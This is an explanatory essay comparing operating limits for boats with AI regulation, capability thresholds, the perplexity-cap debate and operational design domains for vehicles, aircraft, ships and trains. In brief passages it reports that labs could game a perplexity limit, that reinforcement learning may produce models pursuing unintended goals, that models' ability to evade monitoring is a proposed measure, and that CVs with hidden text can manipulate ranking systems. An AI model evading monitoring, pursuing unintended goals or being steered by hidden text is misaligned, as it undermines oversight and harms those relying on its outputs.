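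The well-documented loss of the yacht Cheeki Rafiki shows what a search for weather-related accidents can miss. Cheeki Rafiki was a Beneteau First 40.7, a production racing yacht in design category A. In May 2014 it capsized about 720 miles from Nova Scotia while sailing from Antigua to Southampton with a crew of four. Searchers found the upturned hull, with the liferaft still in its usual place, but never found the crew.

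The weather was rough, but well within what a category A boat should withstand. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the loss of the yacht Cheeki Rafiki* (2015) gives a northerly wind of 28 knots (force 7) and a significant wave height of 4.7 m. The waves exceeded the category B limit but were far below the 7 m maximum that the stability standard sets for category A.

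MAIB concluded that the keel had come off. A yacht like this has a heavy lead fin under the hull, and its low weight provides much of the righting lever when the boat heels. Without the keel, the stability curve in the builder's file no longer applies. The investigators thought it unlikely that the yacht had struck a submerged object, because the hull and rudder showed no damage beyond what losing the keel would explain.

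MAIB's explanation centres on the matrix, a frame of stiffeners glued inside the hull that helps carry the keel's load. Groundings and later repairs may have weakened the structure there, and one or more keel bolts may have deteriorated. The keel could then have begun to move, and the worsening sea would have increased the sideways load on it. Because nobody recovered the hull, MAIB calls the causes a matter of some speculation.

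Damage to sister yachts makes the account more plausible. The magazine Yachting World reports that MAIB inspectors visited four other First 40.7s whose matrices had come away around the back of the keel after groundings. Two of them also had damage, or signs of it, further forward, and a fifth yacht had signs of detachment in both areas. People in the trade commonly blame the forward damage on slamming, which is normal for a boat in waves, so a yacht can lose strength even in the conditions it was built for.

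Cheeki Rafiki had run aground several times between 2007 and 2011, and some of the groundings had led to inspections and repairs. Its crew checked the joint between keel and hull from the water before the first race of a regatta in Antigua, and reportedly again during the regatta, and saw no defects. They set out across the Atlantic within days. Yachting World quotes MAIB's warning that a grounding that seems too light to worry a skipper may still have done significant damage, and that a detached matrix is hard to detect.

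The category A on the plate may have been correct when the yacht left the factory in 2006, but by 2014 the boat may have changed so much that the rating no longer applied. Under today's rules, a new yacht of this length, 11.92 m, would be 8 cm too short to require full outside assessment. The supervised tests available to its builder cover stability and buoyancy, not the strength of the keel's attachment, which was the weak point. MAIB's recommendations dealt with the inspection and repair of such hulls, the dangers of grounding, the planning of ocean passages and the certification of commercial yachts.

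The loss of Cheeki Rafiki also shows how much depends on the wording of the Commission's finding that weather had caused no such accident. The boat was within its wind and wave limits, in a sea that probably added to the load on its damaged keel. An analyst who had to name one cause would write "keel failure", so the loss would not contradict the finding.

### Revision since 2022

The four design categories and the modules in Article 20 had not changed by mid-2026, but a revision was being prepared. The European Boating Association and European Boating Industry had asked for only minor changes to the categories, keeping all four but capping A at force 9 and a wave height of 7 m. Force 9 ends at an average wind of 24.4 m/s, just below storm force, so the cap would express the present exclusion of storms as a number. It would also be lower than the 55 knots (about 28 m/s) in Sail Canada's summary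 of the stability standard. The associations also want the directive itself to explain maximum wave height and gusts, and they put gusts at 30 to 50 per cent above the average wind.

On 21 May 2026, national authorities, the Commission and the industry discussed the evaluation for which British Marine had publicised a survey in October 2025. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services and Emisia, which wrote it, found that the directive still helped boats move freely across the single market. Besides the conversion rules and weak market surveillance, they identified new kinds of propulsion and boats that rise out of the water on foils as sources of pressure. European Boating Industry's account of the meeting mentions no proposal to change the wind and wave limits.

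The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) records that negotiators agreed on 9 June to amend about a dozen product directives, including the one for boats. The amendments concern digital paperwork and "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can write when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Under the parallel regulation for other products, manufacturers may supply instructions digitally but must still give consumers safety information on paper or on the product.

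The other reform, the European Product Act, could reach further because it reviews the general framework that the boat rules take their modules from. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) wrote in June that the Commission would probably adopt its proposals in September. European Boating Industry expects possible changes to CE marking, notified bodies and conformity assessment, which could alter who checks a boat even if the limits for categories A, B, C and D stay the same.

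## What AI rules and company policies sort systems by

The main AI rules sort systems by their purpose and by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers' own policies also sort models by what they can do, and researchers have proposed sorting agents by autonomy. None of these is an operating condition like wind or waves.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, otherwise resembles the boat rules in relying on harmonised standards, notified bodies and the CE marking.

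### Classes by use

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It classes certain other uses as high-risk and attaches most of its requirements to them, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of chatbots and image generators mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI or its output. Makers of most other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

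A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These uses include ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit. Unless a listed system profiles people, its provider can judge for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must document this judgement.

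The class depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for the system, so the same language model can belong to two classes. A company that sells it for summarising meetings has few duties, while one that sells it for ranking job applicants has a high-risk system. Advertising counts as evidence of the purpose, so a provider cannot promote a tool for recruitment and disclaim that use in the small print. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool can take on the provider's duties.

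A skipper who takes a category D dinghy into a gale will soon notice the mistake, because a boat's limits are physical. Misuse of a chatbot is harder to notice, because one that its provider never meant for recruitment will rank CVs as fluently as one built for the job. Classifying systems by intended purpose shows regulators who is responsible for what, but it does little to stop people from using a general system in ways that nobody assessed.

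### Who assesses a high-risk system

| High-risk system | Lightest assessment allowed | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | self-assessment if the provider fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | the product law's own procedure, extended to the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |

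The biometrics rule works like the one for small category C boats. In the other seven areas, no outsider has to check a high-risk system before it goes into use. A provider may assess its own tool that helps officials examine asylum claims, whereas the builder of an 11 m category B yacht must bring in a notified body. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers have experience mainly with product safety.

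None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The bans have applied since February 2025, and two more began on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

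Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. AI providers do not yet have a standard that converts "an appropriate level of accuracy" into measurable thresholds, as the boatbuilders' standard does for stability in "category B".

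### What providers must say about conditions

The instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect them. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must cover performance on particular groups of people and give specifications for the input data. For a face recognition gate at a border, a provider might have to mention poor lighting, old passport photographs and a higher error rate for children.

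This comes close to requiring an operating envelope. But each provider chooses which circumstances to list and how to measure them, so a buyer may be unable to compare the lists for two rival products. The two numbers in the boat manual do mean the same thing for every boat, but they leave out steep waves and sandbars.

### Compute as a threshold

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as large language models, because they have no single intended purpose. All providers must supply documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

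A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate for the training compute of a standard language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10^25, just over. The provider can argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk after all, and the Commission can designate a model below it, looking at such things as test results and the number of users.

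Compute appeals for the same reasons that minimum weight did in the first edition of the boat stability standard. It is easy to find, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it tends to rise with the property that matters, but it is still a proxy. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. He pointed to signs that this approach was reaching its limit and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Pretraining has since sped up again, contrary to that prediction, but the worry about the proxy still applies. The Act's total includes later training as well as pretraining, but not the computing power a model uses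 when it answers, although more of that can also improve the answers.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks try to measure capability directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the weapons area, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

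As with boat tiers, crossing one of these thresholds triggers heavier requirements. But a higher design category means that a boat can withstand stronger wind and higher waves, while a higher capability level means that a model can do more damage. A capability test also has to find the most that a model can do, and testers who use weak prompts or poor tools will underestimate it.

### The proposal to use perplexity

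In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on testers' skill in this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported his call for shared limits with perplexity as a common metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p
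perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still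 monitor what models do, but the post does not give a figure for it or specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

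His main objection is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which also had about the same loss, and attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

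Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A lab could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is no weaker. For instance, it might keep a certain kind of text out of pretraining and teach the material later.

He also expects a cap on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue something their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that labs could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

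In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights could still improve under such a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the leading edge of these models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that held everywhere, freezing perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold at the leading labs, especially if a cap left later training as their main way to improve.

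OpenAI's history also supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and rapid gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have covered the larger GPT-4.5 but not the reasoning models that accounted for most of the progress.

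Mowshowitz also points out that scores from different labs are hard to compare, partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one lab's method divides it into 25 tokens and the other's into 20. If the first model has a perplexity of 4, the second has 4^(25/20), or about 5.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not differences caused by training data.

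Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan says the limits would rest on "loss and other measurements", and would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity may also be a better basis than compute. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which a compute threshold doesn't capture.

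### Levels of autonomy

An agent's danger also depends on how often it stops to check with the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | the user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | collaborator | user and agent plan and work together |
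| 3 | consultant | the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | approver | the agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for a risky step |
| 5 | observer | the user can watch and stop the agent |

The three researchers treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable model wait for instructions at every step. The level alone therefore indicates little about risk. A level 4 agent that pays invoices can empty a bank account, but it asks for approval as rarely as a level 4 agent that renames holiday photographs.

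Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, given its technical specification and operating environment. J3016 makes a similar separation for cars, with one scale for how much of the driving the system does and an operational design domain (ODD) for where and when it does it.

### How operating conditions compare

| Basis for sorting | What it decides today | What it captures | What it misses |
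|---|---|---|---|
| Use | legal class and route of assessment under the AI Act | who could suffer if the system fails | how hard the inputs are, and uses the provider did not intend |
| Compute | extra duties for general-purpose models in the EU | roughly how capable a model might be, before training ends | efficiency gains, and computing power spent on answering |
| Capability | safeguards under developers' own frameworks | what a model could do, including in the wrong hands | where people will use it and with what permissions |
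| Autonomy | nothing in the AI Act's classes | how much a person supervises | what the agent can reach, and how well it works |

Sorting by operating conditions would fill a gap in the first row. Two systems for ranking job applicants belong to the same high-risk class even if one handles standard forms in a single language and the other reads free-form CVs in thirty languages, including CVs with hidden text meant to manipulate the system. The second faces much harder conditions, but the Act allows both providers to assess themselves. But conditions could not replace the other measures. A model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous even in easy conditions, such as when the request is in plain English.

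The Act deals with operating conditions in several places besides the instructions. Its definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Training and test data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting the provider intends for the system, so a system for Finnish roads needs data that reflect those roads. These provisions affect what a provider must do and document, but a provider who names harsher conditions does not face a stricter assessment as a result.

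One indirect exception involves boats. Annex I, as adopted in 2024, includes the Recreational Craft Directive. Suppose a builder installs a learned collision-avoidance system as a safety component on a 13 m boat. The AI system is high-risk if the boat is in category C, because the boat then needs full outside assessment, but in category D the builder may self-declare, so the same software is not high-risk by this route. The details could change before the rules take effect in August 2028, since SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a relief mechanism for particular sectors among the 2026 amendments.

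Wind and waves would thus decide the legal class of an AI system, but they are a poor guide to how hard its job is. Rough water can hide a small boat from a camera, but a sheltered harbour, which is category D water, may be harder still on a sunny Saturday, when there are swimmers, paddleboards and glare.

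## Specifying and monitoring operating conditions for vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains

Two numbers, wind force and wave height, define the conditions for a boat. An automated car's operational design domain (ODD), which states where the car can drive, must also describe the road, the light and the other traffic. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common list of headings and a format for ODDs, but leaves the limits to whoever writes each one.

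### Writing the domain for a car

ISO groups the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features, such as junctions and the type, shape, edges and surface of the road. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The engineer includes or excludes each condition, or allows it only in combination with another. For example, speeds above 50 km/h might be allowed only on a dry road.

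The boundaries have to be objective, so "no heavy rain" needs a figure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, give bands for a system that parks cars without a driver:

| Condition | Measured by | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | centimetres per hour | light below 0.25, moderate from 0.25, heavy from 0.77 |
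| Fog | visibility in metres | five bands, divided at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 |
| Snow | visibility in kilometres | light from 1, moderate from 0.5, heavy below 0.5 |
| Speed | kilometres per hour | low below 31, medium from 31 to 60, high above 60 |

These four conditions alone give 135 combinations, and the full list adds lighting, sun angle, road shape and road surface. The two researchers chose the conditions by starting with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and working backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause the hazard.

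They then refined the limits with a decision tree, an algorithm that learns thresholds from data, here from simulated drives. Some of the rules they published look wrong. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather outside the domain and another puts it inside. In very heavy rain at that speed, the car is inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is higher. Someone who understands how fog affects driving has to check such rules before a car relies on them.

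### Conditions designed for and conditions met

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain covers the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet where its owner wants to use it, and the current operational domain covers the conditions around it at a given moment. If a town that gets a week of snow each year orders a shuttle bus to run all year, the bus's target domain includes snow. Its ODD may exclude snow, in which case the current domain is outside the ODD whenever it snows.

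The target domain is often wider than the ODD, and ISO accepts that no ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet in the real world. It therefore wants makers to build in fallback manoeuvres for when a vehicle leaves its ODD. It also calls for tests outside the ODD to check whether the system stays off when someone tries to switch it on. The standard does not cover how the vehicle should monitor the conditions.

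Permitted operating conditions can be very narrow. In June 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, which takes over the driving in slow highway traffic. The permit covered highways in certain regions, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). It excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads, along with any weather found to affect the system's performance. That last exclusion is sensible, but a forecast alone can't show when it applies, because it depends on the car as well as the weather. German regulators first approved the system for speeds up to 60 km/h, then raised the limit to 95 km/h in December 2024, so the permitted conditions also varied by country and date.

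Rules for cars with no driver to hand over to are newer. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global ones on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They rest on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that the draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD themselves, monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

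Location is still difficult to handle when specifying operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records proposed guidance under which a manufacturer might move into a new area without changing the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. The guidance treats areas with different traffic laws or driving behaviour as a separate case. For example, a car from Munich may cope with another city's roads and rain but wrongly predict what drivers there will do.

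### Two domains in one aircraft

Aviation regulators have had to deal with systems in which only one component learns. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, builds on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the learned component only, whereas the car industry uses ODD for the whole system.

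The component's domain needs more detail than the system's because engineers use its ranges and distributions to decide what training data to collect, check whether the data are complete and representative, and specify how the component should handle inputs outside the domain. Suppose a landing aid combines radio guidance with a learned detector that finds the runway in a camera image. The aircraft may be able to land in fog on radio guidance alone, so fog belongs in the system's domain but not in the detector's. The detector's domain would also need entries that a pilot wouldn't normally consider, such as the runway's width in pixels.

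The preprint tests its method on a collision-avoidance system of the ACAS X family, which advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X looks up its advice in precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the data, but they introduce errors, so researchers have proposed a hybrid design that keeps the advice correct. This case is unusually favorable for a learned component because the original data contain the right answer for every entry. Engineers can compare the network's output with those answers, which they could never do for every image a camera might take.

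### An envelope for a whole ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, uses both levels in its code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code has applied on a non-mandatory basis since 1 July. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) lists the next steps: a working group in December 2026 to plan an experience-gathering phase, a mandatory code by July 2030, and entry into force in January 2032.

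IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes text stating that each ship should have an operational envelope covering its area of operation, traffic, communications, environmental limits and the division of work between people and machines. Within this envelope, each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own operational design domain (ODD), which can include the maximum wind speed and wave height. Boat design categories also use wind speed and wave height, but here the ship's designers choose the values.

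A single system can leave its ODD without taking the ship out of its envelope. IMO lays down what should happen as matters get worse:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| One system leaves its ODD, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | The ship carries on in a "degraded state" |
| The ship leaves its envelope | It enters a predefined fallback state, which its designers must be able to test |
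| The situation goes beyond the fallback state | The crew or remote operators activate a contingency plan |

If fog obscures the view of an automated coastal ship's cameras, the ship may continue at lower speed using radar, provided its designers foresaw this and included it in the operating envelope. If it then loses its link to the control centre on land, it might hold its position until the link returns. If the engine also fails and the ship drifts towards rocks, somebody has to send a tug. IMO wants a human master to be responsible for every such ship, whatever its mode of operation.

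A ship's certificate is tied more closely to later changes than a boat's category is. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey, and the operator should re-evaluate the written concept of operations after any change to hardware, software, operation or management. Under the recreational boat rules, a boat's category is reassessed only after a major conversion.

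### Limits on an image

Engineers at the train maker Alstom want railways to borrow the idea for all their AI systems. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model, developed by the French research programme Confiance.ai, that detects defects in photographs of welds. Domain experts set limits on brightness, on the rotation of the part (up to 30 degrees either way) and on its displacement in the image (up to 5 mm).

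These limits are much like limits on wind and waves. There are only a few of them, software can measure them in each photograph, and the factory can keep to them by bolting down the camera. But they describe only how the photograph was taken. The factory has much less control over what can go wrong with a weld than over the angle of the part, and a photograph can meet all three limits while showing a kind of crack, or a new alloy, that was missing from the training data.

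Trains also show that a system can have well-specified operating conditions and still be far from safe. The most demanding railway functions have a tolerable hazard rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of operation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare this with the typical target accuracy for AI models, which is 80 to 99 per cent. Accuracy is measured per decision rather than per hour, but a model that is right 99 per cent of the time and makes one decision a minute errs 0.6 times an hour, which is 60 million times the higher of the two hazard rates. Most errors would not be dangerous, and other equipment could catch some of the rest, but the gap explains why the Alstom engineers say that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

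### Deriving a domain from data

Experts can quickly write down the limits for a weld photograph, but they may not know them for an aircraft, where the safe range of one quantity depends on several others. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore constructs the operating domain from records of past operation.

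Their method places a smooth bump over every recorded state that belongs in the domain. In one dimension, the height of a bump at distance d from its record is

a = exp(−d² / 2w²)

where w is the bump's width. The method then combines all N bumps into one score between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_N)

A new state belongs to the domain if its score, A, reaches a threshold. A state one width from a single record has a score of 0.61, and a second record at the same distance raises it to 0.85. A state three widths from a single record has a score of 0.01.

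The widths also come from the data. Records with close neighbours get wide bumps, which join up to cover the gaps between them, while isolated records get narrow ones. If engineers have examples of states that must stay outside, the algorithm shrinks the bumps nearest to each state until that state's score is low enough. To set the threshold, the engineers hold back some valid records and choose a value that wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10 per cent.

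The German Aerospace Center researchers tested this on two collision-avoidance datasets whose true domain they knew. One has 622,110 records of vertical manoeuvres, and the other has 385,925 of horizontal manoeuvres. They scored a million test states for each. More than 99 per cent of the states the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10 per cent, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid vertical states and 46 per cent of the valid horizontal ones.

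The 10 per cent guarantee applies to future states drawn in the same way as the records, and many of the test states were far from any recorded state. The derived domain is therefore cautious, and excludes about half of the conditions the system could have handled. An operator might accept that for an aircraft with a pilot on board, but would find it frustrating in a delivery robot.

The derived region matches the true one less closely when there are more dimensions. On an artificial domain with five dimensions and few records, the two overlapped by less than 3 per cent under the standard settings and a fixed threshold. A different width setting raised the overlap to as much as 59 per cent. Recalibrating the threshold helps, but ISO's headings for a car cover many more than five attributes.

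Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain shows where data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. If drivers regularly take a certain bend too fast without crashing, the domain will include that speed. The researchers present the domain as one piece of evidence in a safety case and a supplement to expert judgement.

### Giving the domain probabilities

A learned system's test results depend on how often each operating condition occurs in the test, but a list of permitted conditions does not include those frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86 per cent when those numbers are reversed. Both tests stay within the permitted domain and are calculated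 correctly, but neither matches the accuracy expected in Germany, which is 90.7 per cent because there are about four cats to every three dogs.

Wiesbrock's solution assigns a probability to every class of situation in the domain. A complete table of these probabilities would be impractical to maintain, so the engineer enters only the overall frequency of each attribute and a simple description of how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both.

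The dependencies matter because the overall frequency of each condition does not determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose it rains 20 per cent of the time and is dark 40 per cent. Rain and darkness coincide 8 per cent of the time if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. If a detector misses 5 per cent of obstacles on rainy nights and 0.1 per cent otherwise, its overall miss rate is 0.49 per cent if rain and darkness are independent, and 0.84 per cent if they coincide 15 per cent of the time.

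Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the domain into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two samples from the same class. He admits that nobody can fully achieve this in practice, but reports that in earlier experiments even a rough statistical model gave much better results than the usual method of covering combinations evenly.

With the probabilities in place, a tester can work out how many random samples are enough. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developer expects:

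n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and reflect how much risk the tester will accept of failing a good system or passing a bad one. If both risks are 5 per cent and the system is twice as good as required, a limit of one failure in 100 requires about 3,100 test cases, and a limit of one in a million requires about 32 million. Photographing 32 million people on railway tracks is impractical, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation. Testers then also have to establish how closely the simulation matches a real railway.

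An average over the domain can also hide a serious fault. In one of his examples, a train may miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. The detector misses people with light skin at a hundredth of the permitted rate and people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. With equal numbers of both, it roughly meets the requirement on average. The requirement has to hold for each group separately, and the tester can check this by restricting the distribution to one group at a time.

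### Noticing that conditions have changed

IMO expects each autonomous system on a ship to detect whether it is still within its ODD. The most direct way to do this is to measure the listed conditions with a rain sensor, a thermometer or a map position. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance go further by feeding live measurements into a probabilistic network, which estimates how reliable the parking system's obstacle detector is at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is.

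Sensors of this kind can miss conditions that nobody listed. To catch these, engineers use out-of-distribution detection, which compares the system's inputs with its training or test data. Such a detector might flag an image of a road covered in plastic sheeting even if rain, light and temperature are all within limits.

The scores of Christensen and colleagues can serve as a monitor too, since they fall gradually as conditions move away from the records and can trigger a warning before the boundary. To test this, the researchers removed one region of the vertical collision-avoidance domain and measured how often different methods wrongly accepted states from it:

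| Method | States from the excluded region wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull (the tightest shape without dents around all the records) | 54.7% |
| Bumps, without examples from the excluded region | 4.2% |
| Bumps, with examples from the excluded region | 0.55% |

The convex hull fails because it fills in any hole in the middle of the data. The method in the last row gives the best result, but it needs examples of the danger in advance. The researchers warn that the method can't be guaranteed to exclude unsafe regions it has no examples of.

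The comparison leaves out neural detectors, although they are a common choice for images. A learned monitor would need its own training data, safety evidence and operational design domain (ODD), as well as a separate check that it was still within that ODD.

No amount of engineering removes the errors altogether. For any detector that judges one input at a time, basic statistics gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − T

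where T, the total variation distance, measures how far the familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose T is 0.6 for ordinary dull days and a thin fog that degrades the system. A detector that raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of dull-day images must then miss at least 30 per cent of the foggy ones. A larger network can't beat this bound, because some images are equally at home in both sets.

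Waiting for more images helps if they are not near-copies of each other, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. T is also unknown for a hazard that nobody has imagined. Every useful detector accepts most familiar inputs, so it will never flag a new hazard whose inputs all resemble the ones it accepts.

False alarms also add up. A monitor that checks once a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and independent errors, raises 3.6 false alarms an hour on average. An operator who finds that too many will raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor will then miss more real departures from the operating conditions.

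Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using a robustness certificate as another trigger. The certificate guarantees that no change to an input smaller than a certain size would alter the model's output, and the system can call for help when that size is too small. However, the certificate shows only that the output is stable, and a model can consistently give the wrong output for a signal it was not trained on.

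### Falling back to a safe state

The right next step depends on the machine. A car can stop, a train can brake and a ship can often hold its position. The weld inspector can pass the photograph to a person. An aircraft in flight has nowhere to stop safely, so its learned component must be able to disengage and leave the work to a pilot or a conventional system.

Under an earlier UN rule for automated lane keeping, a car's system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself. The car covers 167 m in that time at 60 km/h and 264 m at 95 km/h. Either the monitor must detect the end of the operating domain that far ahead, or the system must keep driving safely for ten seconds beyond it. A map can show where a motorway ends, but a cloudburst comes with less warning, so a prudent manufacturer declares a limit well inside what the system can handle.

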